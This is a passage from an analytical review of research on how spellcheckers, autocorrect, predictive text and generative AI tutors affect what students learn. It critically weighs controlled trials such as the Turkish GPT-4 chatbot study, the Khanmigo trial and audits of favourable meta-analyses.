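A student who types "recieve" has tried to spell the word before the spellchecker underlines it, so the correction can act as feedback. The calculator's answer did the same for Pyke and LeFevre's participants when they tried to remember the answer first. This is some reason to expect students to learn from a spellchecker, as long as they notice their mistakes. The few experiments on this were short, and most involved people learning a foreign language. They suggest that learners pick up spellings when they have to deal with the correction themselves.

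### Flagging, suggesting and correcting

When a spellchecker only flags errors, the writer still has to produce the right spelling, but if it also suggests replacements, the writer only has to recognize the right one. Autocorrect replaces a misspelled word when the writer starts the next one, usually without a prompt, so the writer may never know there was a mistake. Predictive text, common on phones, offers the whole word after the first few letters, so the writer may not try to spell the rest.

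A spellchecker that looks up each word in a list cannot catch a correctly spelled wrong word, such as "fist" for "first". *Children's use of the spell checker during the composing process* (Figueredo, 2006) studied children in grades 4 and 6 as they wrote a short story in Microsoft Word. The software flagged 160 misspellings by the fourth graders but missed 50 wrong words, and it flagged 138 by the sixth graders but missed 53. The children did not try to correct any of the missed errors, which were about a quarter of the total. Some newer spellcheckers also check the surrounding words, so they can catch some of these errors.

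A spellchecker's suggestions depend on how close the attempt is to the right spelling. In Figueredo's example, the software's only suggestion for "cautous" was "cautious". For "caushus", the right word came second on the list, and for "caushis" it did not appear at all. Weak spellers therefore often get the least help. According to Figueredo, *Spelling Checkers and Students with Learning Disabilities* (MacArthur, 1996) tested ten spellcheckers on errors made by students with learning disabilities. On average, they suggested the right word for 53 percent of all misspellings but only 23 percent of the more severe ones. Microsoft has since improved its suggestions, so these figures are probably too low for current software.

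### What learners remember afterwards

*Learning to spell in second grade using the spelling checker* (Bosman et al., 2007) tested the youngest learners in these experiments, Dutch second graders (roughly ages 7 to 8). The children typed words on a word processor under three conditions: no feedback, feedback only on whether each word was right, and suggestions for misspelled words. They learned something even without feedback, but their spelling improved substantially more with it.

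Feedback that showed only whether a word was right helped equally with native Dutch words and loanwords. Suggested spellings helped more with native words, for which the software offered better suggestions. A young child who cannot yet spell a word is unlikely to be able to tell when the suggestions are poor.

*Can a ‘pedagogical’ spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* (Blázquez-Carretero and Woore, 2021) describes a 2017 experiment by Lin, Liu and Paas with 88 Taiwanese university students of English. All the students proofread a passage with 23 misspellings. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without help, with red underlining, with underlining and a list of suggestions, or with underlining and a computer dictionary.

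Immediately afterwards, all three groups that had seen underlining were better than the unaided group at finding and correcting errors in similar passages. A day later they were still better at finding errors, but only the students who had used suggestions or the dictionary were better at correcting them. That makes sense, because a student who sees only an underline knows that "recieve" is wrong but has no correct spelling to remember.

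The students were correcting someone else's writing, and those without help could overlook a misspelling and never see the correct spelling. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learn more from proofreading with a spellchecker than without one, but it did not compare a spellchecker with a spelling lesson.

A little extra work may help people remember a spelling. In *Effects of digital dictionary format on incidental acquisition*, Liu, Fan and Paas (2014) studied 45 Taiwanese learners of English. Some looked up words by clicking on them, and others had to type them in. Typing took longer, but the learners who typed did better on a surprise spelling test and spent less time on it. They had practised putting the letters in order, which a spelling test also requires.

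In *The Influence of Spell-Checkers on Students’ Ability to Generate Repairs*, Rimbar (2017) reached a more negative conclusion from a study of 30 first-year pupils at a secondary school in Sarawak, Malaysia. All took down the same English dictation, which contained 35 commonly misspelled words. Fourteen pupils wrote it by hand, typed it with a spellchecker, and then wrote it by hand again. The other 16 wrote it by hand twice.

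The spellchecker group spelled an average of 22.9 words correctly at first, 28.3 with the spellchecker and 25.2 after it was taken away. The comparison group went from 24.2 to 24.5. Neither the spellchecker group's overall gain nor its final lead was statistically significant. Pupils repeated errors that the spellchecker had helped them remove, and Rimbar concluded that they had not learned the corrections.

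The results are less conclusive. The spellchecker group gained about two words more than the comparison group, or 0.28 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used for the calculator trials, a study would need about 200 pupils in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. Even if the difference was real, the spellchecker may not have caused it, because those pupils had also practised the dictation one more time.

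Some pupils did not seem to be thinking about the words at all. One used the spellchecker and turned "once upon a time" into "One open time". Another typed "emajin" for "imagine" and got suggestions such as "remain" and "email". Rimbar thought pupils were just trying to get rid of the underlines. The results had already appeared in a master's thesis, Rimbar (2013), so the software was older than the article's date suggests.

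### When autocorrect hides the mistake

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore tested whether it matters that users don't notice autocorrect working. They recruited 107 adults, with an average age of 20, who were taking summer Spanish courses in Spain. For about ten minutes each day on five consecutive days, the participants typed sentences they heard. One group used Microsoft Word with its spellchecker, another used a plain text editor without one, and a third used a teaching spellchecker that explained each error.

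If someone typed "differente", for example, Word changed it to "diferente" without comment. The teaching spellchecker gave the right spelling, explained that no Spanish word contains "ff", and listed other words that follow the rule, such as "oficina". The researchers tested everyone in the plain text editor before the exercises and again on the Monday after the last session. Each test had 26 places where learners of Spanish often make a mistake.

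The group with the teaching spellchecker cut its average number of errors from 11.0 to 4.7, and the Word group went from 11.7 to 8.4. The group without a spellchecker also improved, from 10.5 to 8.8, perhaps because all the participants were taking four hours of Spanish lessons a day. After adjusting for first-test scores, the researchers found that the teaching spellchecker group was well ahead of the other two, but the Word group was not significantly better than the group without a spellchecker.

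Those averages combine two sets of words on which the Word group performed differently. The researchers chose the words so that Word would autocorrect half of the expected errors and offer a list of suggestions for the other half. The table shows the average number of errors out of 13 for each half.

| Spellchecker used | Errors Word autocorrects, before | After | Errors Word gives a list for, before | After |
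|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching spellchecker | 6.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft Word | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 6.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

On words for which Word had offered a list of spellings, its users made 3.0 fewer errors on the second test than on the first, while people without a spellchecker made 0.9 fewer. On words that Word had autocorrected, its users made only 1.1 fewer errors, against 0.6 for people without a spellchecker. The group with the teaching spellchecker made 3.1 fewer errors on these same words, so their spellings could be learned in a week.

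Blázquez-Carretero and Woore suggest that people learn from a correction when they notice how it differs from what they wrote. They advise language learners to turn autocorrect off. The figures support that advice, but the researchers tested each half of the errors separately and did not test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Word users also had to both notice the error and choose from the list, so the experiment cannot show which helped them.

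Only 82 participants took the study's second test, and almost half the original sample missed a third test a week later. Weaker spellers in the group without a spellchecker were especially likely to be missing, which would have made that group look better than it was. The researchers therefore left the third test out of their analysis, so it is unknown how long the gains lasted.

The evidence on predictive text is weaker. *Exploring the effects of a keyboard prediction tool* reports that 40 Kurdish university students of English misspelled an average of 23 words when they wrote eight dictated sentences on paper, and it attributes the errors to predictive text. But students who had never used predictive text might have done as badly, so a high error count in one dictation cannot show what caused the errors.

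### Cleaner writing with the spellchecker on

Other researchers have looked at the text students produce with a spellchecker, which tests how well they spell with help. In Figueredo's study, children in both grades corrected an average of 86 percent of the errors they tried to fix with the spellchecker. When they picked a word from its list of suggestions, they chose the right one about 95 percent of the time, regardless of its position.

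Some children combined the software with what they knew. One typed "probly" and did not find "probably" on the list of suggestions. The child then used some knowledge of how the word sounds to change it to "probobly", and the right word appeared. The process took 48 seconds. The study did not test whether children remembered the spellings they had corrected, so it shows only that children of nine or ten can use a spellchecker competently.

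*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* (Riano and Margolin, 2017) compared good and poor spellers among 64 college students. With a spellchecker, both groups made fewer spelling errors in a story they wrote, but not fewer homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which". Poor spellers benefited more than good spellers when correcting a story written by someone else. They were also more likely to report putting less effort into spelling when they had the tool. They may get less practice as a result, or they may just save time on words they could not have spelled anyway.

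### Students with disabilities, and attention to content

For a student with dyslexia, producing a readable essay today may matter more than practising spelling. MacArthur found that students with learning disabilities in grades 5 to 7 corrected 37 percent of their spelling errors with a spellchecker and 9 percent without one. The software missed about 30 percent of the errors, but students usually picked the right word when it appeared among the suggestions.

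A more recent study found a much larger benefit. In *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia*, O’Rourke, Connelly and colleagues (2020) asked 18 students with dyslexia and 18 other students to write two short essays in Word, one with the spellchecker and one without. Both groups left almost no misspelled words when they used the spellchecker. They could correct a word while they still had it in mind, whereas MacArthur's students were revising drafts they had written a week earlier. College students with dyslexia are probably also better at reading a list of suggestions than younger children with a wider range of difficulties.

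Removing misspellings can also make marking fairer. *Effectiveness of a remedial educational program on enhancing spelling skills* cites earlier research in which markers rated the content of a text 0.38 standard deviations lower when 3 to 13 percent of the words were misspelled. That penalty would move an average essay from the 50th percentile to about the 35th, with no change in its ideas. According to O'Rourke and colleagues, many British universities ban spellcheckers in examinations and instead ask markers to ignore the spelling of students with dyslexia. Markers may find this hard if misspellings affect how they judge the ideas.

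Supporters also hope spellcheckers free attention for content, as calculators may in word problems. There are good reasons to think spelling takes up attention. O'Rourke and colleagues cite a study in which spelling accounted for 28 percent of the revisions by adults with dyslexia and less than 2 percent of those by other adults. In another study, children with dyslexia composed essays as good as their classmates' when they dictated them.

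Yet in O'Rourke and colleagues' experiment, the spellchecker improved the essays' spelling but not their quality otherwise. With 36 students, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Spellcheckers may also free less attention than dictation does. A student who dictates never has to think about spelling, but one who uses a spellchecker still has to try to spell each word and deal with any underlines, which may be distracting.

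*A preliminary look at the impact of spell checker use* also gives no sign that spellcheckers free writers' attention. Researchers randomly chose half of 61 adult learners of English to have a spellchecker in a writing test. People who used it made fewer spelling errors but also wrote fewer words, and they wrote more slowly on one of the two tasks. The test takers chose whether to use the tool, so those who did may already have been more careful writers.

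Students with learning disabilities still benefit from learning to spell. *Why Teaching Spelling Can Boost Students' Reading Skills* (Schwartz, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 59 studies of spelling lessons for students from kindergarten to grade 9 who had learning disabilities or were at risk of them. The lessons improved spelling a little and helped with reading. A spellchecker can correct an essay, but there is no evidence here that it improves reading, and a student has to read well to choose from its suggestions.

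### Years of use and national standards

The experiments by Lin and colleagues, Rimbar, and Blázquez-Carretero and Woore produced usable results from 200 people in all, far fewer than the two large calculator reviews covered. None of the experiments followed children for years. Lin and colleagues gave their delayed test after one day, and the main test in the Spanish experiment came after a weekend.

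Such short delays could make the results look too good, especially for weak spellers, because a test on the first day would miss any later decline. *Orthographic Learning of Inconsistent Non-Words in Good and Poor Spellers*, a December 2025 study of French spelling, found that poor spellers could seem to learn new spellings as well as good spellers at first but had fallen behind a week later.

*Use of predictive text in text messaging* (Waldron, Wood and Kemp, 2016) followed primary pupils, secondary pupils and university students for a year. Secondary pupils who used predictive text made more spelling errors than those who did not. But in both primary and secondary school, pupils' spelling was unrelated to how consistently they used it over the year. If predictive text gradually harmed spelling, the most consistent users should have spelled worst. The difference among secondary pupils may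 instead arise because weaker spellers are more likely to turn it on.

Claims about whole populations are even harder to test. Rimbar recounts that in 2012 Oxford University Press analysed more than 33 million words written by children aged 7 to 13 and blamed their difficulty with everyday words on growing reliance on spellcheckers. A collection of children's writing can show which words they misspell, but attributing the errors to spellcheckers would require comparable writing by children who use them less.

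American college papers seem to show the opposite trend. Lunsford and Lunsford's *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* repeated a 1980s study of errors in student writing. According to Excelsior OWL's *20 Most Common Writing Errors* (2016), spelling had been the most common error in the 1980s by three to one, but by 2006 it made up only 5 percent of errors and the wrong word had become the most common. Many students were using spellcheckers by 2006, so the later figure doesn't show whether they could spell better or worse than students in the 1980s without the software. Choosing badly from a spellchecker's suggestions can also produce a wrong word, though wrong words have many other causes.

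Pan, Rickard and Bjork (2021) counted about 250 schools, most of them American, that had cut back or dropped traditional spelling lessons, such as weekly word lists and tests. Some US states had also stopped measuring spelling in their standardized tests. *Spellcheck Won't Cut It. Here's Why Kids Need Spelling Instruction* (Heubeck, 2025) describes a similar decline in spelling instruction in literacy lessons.

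If students now spell worse unaided, the cause could as easily be fewer spelling lessons as spellcheckers. The two causes may be connected, because a school is more likely to drop spelling lessons if its staff believe software has made them unnecessary. Turning off the spellchecker would do little to help students who had never had the lessons.

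## Controlled trials of generative AI and what students learn

Students usually produce better work while they have a generative AI tool. When they later work without it, some trials find that they have learned more than other students, some find that they have learned less, and many find no difference. Two reviews from Stanford University collect the studies that best isolate the effect of AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found 20 such studies in March, and an update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues that November raised the total to 52.

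### What the Stanford reviews found

The 52 studies came from a collection of 1,686 papers, so about 3 percent met the reviewers' standard. Forty-two of the 52 examined tools that students use. The November update added 28 of them. Most of those 28 came from universities, and only five came from American schools, where the March review had found none.

Only two of the five American school studies were randomized. The larger is a mathematics trial in Tennessee, described below. In the other, by Heldreth and colleagues, 58 high school students learned neuroscience from either an AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and feedback or an ordinary digital textbook. The AI group did better immediately and several days later. But quizzes help people remember with or without AI, and the trial did not test the features separately.

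In March, Fesler and colleagues concluded that students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but that results on unaided tests were mixed. They also thought tools that guide students step by step looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots. By November, the evidence for favoring guided tools had weakened. Walker and colleagues instead stressed the difference between using AI to understand material and using it to produce work. Using it to understand material looked better for learning, but neither use consistently improved learning.

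The reviewers used a language model for most of the first screening, so they may have missed some relevant studies. Google's charity, Google.org, is one of the review's three funders. Three of the 52 studies, including the neuroscience one, are trials that Google ran or helped run on its own tools.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper later published in a journal. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

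The researchers varied only the practice period. Some classes had a general-purpose chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some had a tutoring chatbot based on the same model, and the rest had only their textbook and notes. The tutoring chatbot had instructions to give hints without the answer, and teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common student mistakes. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

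| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| General-purpose chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

Students with either chatbot scored higher than those without AI in practice, but not on the exam. The general-purpose chatbot group scored about 5 points lower on the exam than students who had never had AI. The researchers report this as a 17 percent loss, which sounds larger because the average score was only 32. The effect size is −0.19, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 42nd. Students with the tutoring chatbot did about as well on the exam as those without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

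Students' most common message to the general-purpose chatbot was "What is the answer?" The researchers asked it that question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51 percent of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, their scores should have fallen most on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong.

Bastani and colleagues found only weak signs of this and concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Their estimates imply that even a chatbot that never made a mistake would have lowered students' scores by about 3.5 points, although a drop of that size could be due to chance. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so repeating the trial with one would be a better test of the crutch explanation.

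Students with the general-purpose chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the tutoring chatbot thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. Pyke and colleagues' participants had similarly overestimated how many facts they had memorized with the laptop.

The trial is good evidence that students can learn less from an hour of practice with a chatbot than from an hour without one. But they took the exam at the end of the same session, so it could not show whether the gap lasted. Also, only the tutoring chatbot had the correct solutions, so some of its advantage may have come from being accurate rather than from withholding answers.

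### The same software with and without an AI tutor

In the Turkish trial, students without a chatbot also had no laptop. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, made a closer comparison with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All of them used a mathematics program with videos, practice questions and worked solutions for one lesson in March 2026. The researchers randomly gave about half the students a tutoring chatbot within the program.

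When students made a mistake, those without the chatbot saw the worked solution, while those with it usually went through the problem step by step, answering questions along the way. The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, because they thought students would take the help more seriously if they could not skip ahead.

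Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students who made a mistake were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right if they had the tutor, but those with the tutor also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer.

A week later, all the students took a four-question test without the program's help. Among those who had worked under the rule, 40.2 percent of the AI group correctly answered a question like those in the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of the others. Walker and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups did equally well on a matching question about a topic they had not practised. Across all the students, the AI tutor made no clear difference.

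The possible gain is small, but so was the gain from practice. Among students with neither the AI tutor nor the rule, those who had practised the first exercise's topic did about 4 points better on its question than those who had not. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an education policy centre, that the study showed "at least some hints" of value.

In the group without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 29 percentage points, but it did not raise scores a week later. A school that made AI access depend on mastery would therefore need a better test than a short run of correct answers on similar questions.

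### Two years with Khanmigo

The program in that trial started most of its explanations itself when a student made a mistake, while Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy learning site, left it mostly to students to start. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in the same Tennessee district. The paper was published after the Stanford reviewers had finished collecting studies. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Students who were behind in the other grades continued their usual remedial lessons.

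Over a school year, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations on the district's mathematics test, or 2 to 3 percentile points for an average student. The researchers estimate that a student who took part for the whole second year gained 0.14 standard deviations. These gains are about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. The other grades used worksheets, teaching and other software, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the rest of the program.

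Students' messages suggest that Khanmigo contributed little. In the second year, 96 percent of students tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. When students made mistakes, they mostly carried on without asking it for help. Most messages were one- or two-word answers to its questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, an education news site, many students sent off-topic messages or tried to get the answer from Khanmigo.

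The Turkish students had sent the general-purpose chatbot many messages because it gave them answers. Students who mainly wanted to finish the exercise had less reason to use a tutor that withheld answers. If students ignore a tutoring chatbot, it can avoid the harm of a general-purpose one but teach them little. Khan Academy has since redesigned its software so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, but the trial ended before schools got the new version.

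### Writing, reading and programming

Most trials outside mathematics are small and involve university students. The table lists six of them, as Walker and colleagues summarize them.

| Trial | Students | Tool and task | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI, to learn a technical topic and write an essay | Knew more a week later, but wrote no better overall |
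| Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) | 55 university students and staff | ChatGPT, to write essays | 83% could not quote from their own essay, against 11% of the others |
| Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) | 344 English pupils aged 14 to 15 | A GPT-3.5 chatbot, to study two passages | Understood and remembered less than pupils who took notes |
| Barcaui (2025) | 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT, to prepare a presentation | Scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
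| Gardella and colleagues (2026) | 22 US programming students | GitHub Copilot, to write programs | Did no better a week later than after working with a human partner |
| Lehmann and colleagues (2025) | German and Dutch university students | ChatGPT 3.5, to learn Python | No overall difference |

The striking result from Kosmyna and colleagues concerns memory for one essay, not writing ability. People who cannot quote their own essay probably did little of the writing, which would worry a teacher who had assigned it as practice. To find out whether they had become worse writers, the researchers would have had to compare essays that both groups later wrote without help.

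Contractor and Reyes had students write an essay without AI. Students who had used AI mainly for drafting wrote better essays while they had it, but that advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. Students who had used it mainly for explanations kept more of their gains. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

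Barcaui's test came much later than most, but the ChatGPT group had spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours against 5.8, which may explain its lower scores. That difference is realistic, since students often use AI to finish sooner, but the trial does not show that students learn less from an hour with ChatGPT than from an hour with a book.

In the trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, pupils who combined the chatbot with note-taking did better than those who used only the chatbot. The pupils still preferred the chatbot and found it more helpful. To take notes, a pupil has to decide what matters and put it into words, and one who asks for a summary can skip both steps.

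The programming trials show a similar gap between finishing a task and understanding it. In a trial by Chen and colleagues with 24 Canadian undergraduates, beginners did better on a coding task with ChatGPT, but their understanding of their programs did not match their performance. However, a finding of no difference in samples as small as 22 and 24 is weak evidence against a modest effect of AI.

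In a larger programming trial in Taiwan, Chung and colleagues gave 770 high school students the same GPT-4o tutor for five months. For some, the software chose each next problem based on how the student had been working; the others did the problems in a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a test without AI. Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of choosing problems for each student rather than the effect of chatbot access.

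AI can also comment on work that students have done themselves. In a trial by Meyer and colleagues, 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 got feedback from either GPT-4 or their teachers on drafts of their English essays. The two groups did not differ significantly in their revisions or in the next piece they wrote. The result is encouraging for teachers with many essays to mark, but it does not show that students learn more from AI feedback.

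In two American studies, sixth graders (roughly ages 11 to 12) who used an AI program called Coursemojo for reading and writing lessons did better on state tests than students who had ordinary lessons. In one of the studies, however, they did no better on a second reading test. Neither study used random assignment, so the schools or teachers that chose the program may have differed from the others in other ways.

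### What students do when nobody is watching

In most trials, researchers decide when students have AI, but students doing homework decide for themselves. Rismanchian and colleagues studied 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a mathematics program that American students use from grade 5 to college. Some problems are text that a student can easily paste into a chatbot, while others involve graphs that were harder to enter. If students were using AI to get answers, their behaviour should have changed more on the text problems after ChatGPT appeared.

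Older students, at least, spent less time on text problems than on graph problems when nobody was supervising. On supervised tests of what they remembered, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70 percent of the text problems right would get about 64 percent.

The study had no data on who used ChatGPT, and something else may have affected text and graph problems differently. But the pattern matches the Turkish result in a far larger group of students, who chose for themselves how to practise. Schools that set text problems as unsupervised homework can probably expect some of the same effect, whatever their policy on AI. Many chatbots now accept a photograph of a graph, so graph problems no longer offer much protection.

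### Trials with clear gains

The largest recent gain in a school trial came from Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers of 1,423 mathematics students in grades 7 and 8 used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half their lessons. Students worked in pairs through prompts towards goals the teacher had set, then discussed them as a class. These students scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than students who had standard lessons, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile.

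Google ran this trial with the education organization Fab AI. The AI classes also had new materials, pair work and a more structured lesson, any of which might have helped in schools where ordinary lessons are less effective. The result shows that this combination can teach mathematics, but not how much of the gain depended on the chatbot.

At Harvard, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor designed for a physics course with good classroom teaching. Each undergraduate had one lesson with the tutor and one in a class built around discussion and problem solving, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned roughly twice as much from the AI tutor, as measured by a test immediately afterwards. Differences in ability cannot explain the result, because the same students had both kinds of lesson. But these were highly selected university students, and two lessons are too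 few to show whether they would keep using the tutor well for a term.

Google and the learning company Eedi tested human-supervised AI tutoring with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Over seven weeks, students who made certain mistakes on a mathematics platform entered a text chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor wrote every message, and in others an AI model called LearnLM drafted the messages and a human tutor approved them.

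Students solved 66 percent of problems on the next topic after AI-drafted tutoring, 61 percent after human tutoring and 56 percent after prewritten hints, according to Stanford's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*. The trial's own report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), estimates the advantage over human tutors at 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4. AI-drafted tutoring was clearly better than prewritten hints but only probably better than human tutoring. Because an adult checked every message, the trial is weak evidence for leaving a 13-year-old alone with a chatbot.

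### Younger children

Few trials include children young enough to be learning their number facts. One of the best known tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, with 637 children aged 8 to 14 in Ghana. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review on the website LessWrong, reports that the Rori group improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test over eight months, while the control group improved by 2.12.

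Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, larger than the gain in Sierra Leone. But a quarter of the children dropped out of the study because they attended school irregularly, which could distort the comparison if different kinds of children left each group. The average also covers six years of schooling, so it does not show whether an eight-year-old gained as much as a 14-year-old.

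Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study of an AI literacy tutor in elementary schools in two high-poverty American districts. According to LA School Report, children were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. The lead researcher, Carly Robinson, said this was far too little use to find out whether the tutor worked. Children used it more when human tutors encouraged them, but their achievement did not improve.

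AI may be easier to use with young children if only the adult sees it. In a Stanford trial in spring 2024, human tutors taught 1,000 elementary students online, and some of the tutors received suggested replies from an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The tutors could edit or ignore the suggestions, and the children did not have to know what to ask an AI. The trial supports giving AI to tutors of young children, but it did not test giving it to the children.

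### Whether hints work better than answers

Later trials have made it less certain that chatbots for students should withhold answers, which seemed the natural conclusion from the Turkish trial. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on their answers to practice tasks. Half got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while the others first got encouragement and hints. Those who saw the answer at once did better on the following test.

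The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Students in the American trial saw the answer only in feedback on work they had submitted, while Turkish students could ask for the answer before trying the problem. This is like the difference between using a calculator to check a remembered answer and using it to get the answer. A chatbot that gives answers may do little harm to students who have already tried the problem.

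Not every trial fits this explanation. Two studies of American university students found no significant learning benefit from making students try first or from starting help automatically when they seemed to be struggling. In a German experiment by Fischer and colleagues, 334 university students studied economics for 25 minutes. Those who could use a chatbot throughout did better than those who had to wait ten minutes for it, and both groups did better than those with only a textbook. University students may be more willing than 15-year-olds to try a problem before asking for help, so making them wait would have less effect.

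Extra advice from the chatbot may not help either. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or a version that also prompted them to use study strategies or to think about why the subject was useful. Students learned about the same amount with each version.

A product's label is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey had solutions and information about common student mistakes, both supplied by the students' own teachers, whereas the German version had only general advice about studying. A school choosing a tool would learn more from testing students without it after a few weeks of use than from whether the developer calls it a tutor.

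### Stronger and weaker students

The trials differ on which students gained most. In Sierra Leone, students who were already better at mathematics gained more, while in Taiwan, beginners benefited most from having the software choose their next problem. Lehmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT left students who began a Python course knowing little further behind the others. Bastani and colleagues found almost no differences between kinds of student. Both chatbots in their trial narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but not on the exam.

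A trial by Anand and Idan suggests that skill with AI can matter more than knowledge of the subject. In the trial, 179 American undergraduates, mostly engineering students, spent three days learning about AI models with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT learned more on average. The benefit did not depend on prior knowledge or grades, but it was larger for students who were better at questioning the chatbot and checking its replies. Engineering students already know a good deal about learning technical subjects, however, so we can't infer much from them about what a ten-year-old can do.

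Deciding when students should get AI requires knowing whether those who have mastered a skill gain more from AI, or lose less, than those who have not. Few of these trials included students with a wide enough range of prior knowledge to make that comparison. The calculator experiment with third graders produced clearer evidence on this question for multiplication facts than any AI trial has yet produced for writing or algebra.

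### Thirty-nine favourable meta-analyses

Other summaries of this research are much more positive. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses on AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws in the studies they included and in how they combined the results.

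Many of the underlying studies did not measure what AI adds to learning. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another measured how anxious students felt after chatting with a bot. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Some studies cited research on generative AI supposedly published before the technology was available. Averaging more studies does not correct these problems.

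One of the 39, which claimed large benefits from ChatGPT, appeared in May 2025 and was retracted almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained. By then hundreds of other papers had cited it, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The 14 that O'Neill audited have more than 3,000 citations between them. O'Neill concludes in the audit, which NEPC quotes, that none of the 14 "provided a valid basis for the claims they advanced".

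O'Neill has since begun analyzing 44 well-designed experiments. Barshay says this new analysis gives a far less optimistic picture than the published reviews. The analysis is also relevant to a possible objection to the audit, that better studies might have shown the same benefits.

In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and coauthors pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found severe publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published. One possible reason is that two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education that O'Neill checked specifically invited research on its benefits.

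The economist Deming (2026) is more hopeful in *The education of an AI skeptic*. Of the 75 studies Deming read, mostly randomized trials, 49 were broadly positive, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative. Publication bias did not seem to be a serious problem, because 9 of the 14 studies with verifiably preregistered plans were positive, almost the same proportion as among all 75.

That check is weaker than it looks. With only 14 studies, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. Deming counted trials with published results, so the count could miss registered trials that were never published, which can be found only by searching the register. Like Suydam's tally of calculator studies, the count doesn't account for the size of each trial. It does show that favourable results are not confined to poor studies, although the critics of the meta-analyses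 could easily be read as implying that they are.

### Short trials and older models

Most of the trials lasted between one session and one term. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years, but students used the tool too little for the trial to show the effects of years of frequent AI use. Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether learning gains last beyond the short term. The calculator trials had the same weakness.

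The gap is widest for young children. In Getting Down to Facts' *Chris Agnew on AI and the Future of Schooling*, Agnew, one of the Stanford reviewers, says there is very little research on AI in early childhood. Advice by age, such as the Harvard recommendations described in Langreo's *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (2026), therefore has few trials of young children to draw on.

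Most of the models are also much weaker than the ones students can use in late 2026. The Turkish trial used GPT-4 in 2023, and several others used the weaker GPT-3.5. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in results between model versions. But it is the kind of research that O'Neill and Bartoš criticize, and it compared ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, which are both old.

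A better model could change the results in either direction. It makes fewer mistakes and may be better at identifying what a student has misunderstood, so the gains in Sierra Leone and at Harvard may understate what a well-designed tutor can now do. But it can also complete more of a student's assignments, including essays and projects that GPT-3.5 did badly, so students who rely on it may now learn even less than the Turkish trial found.

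## Which findings carry over to generative AI

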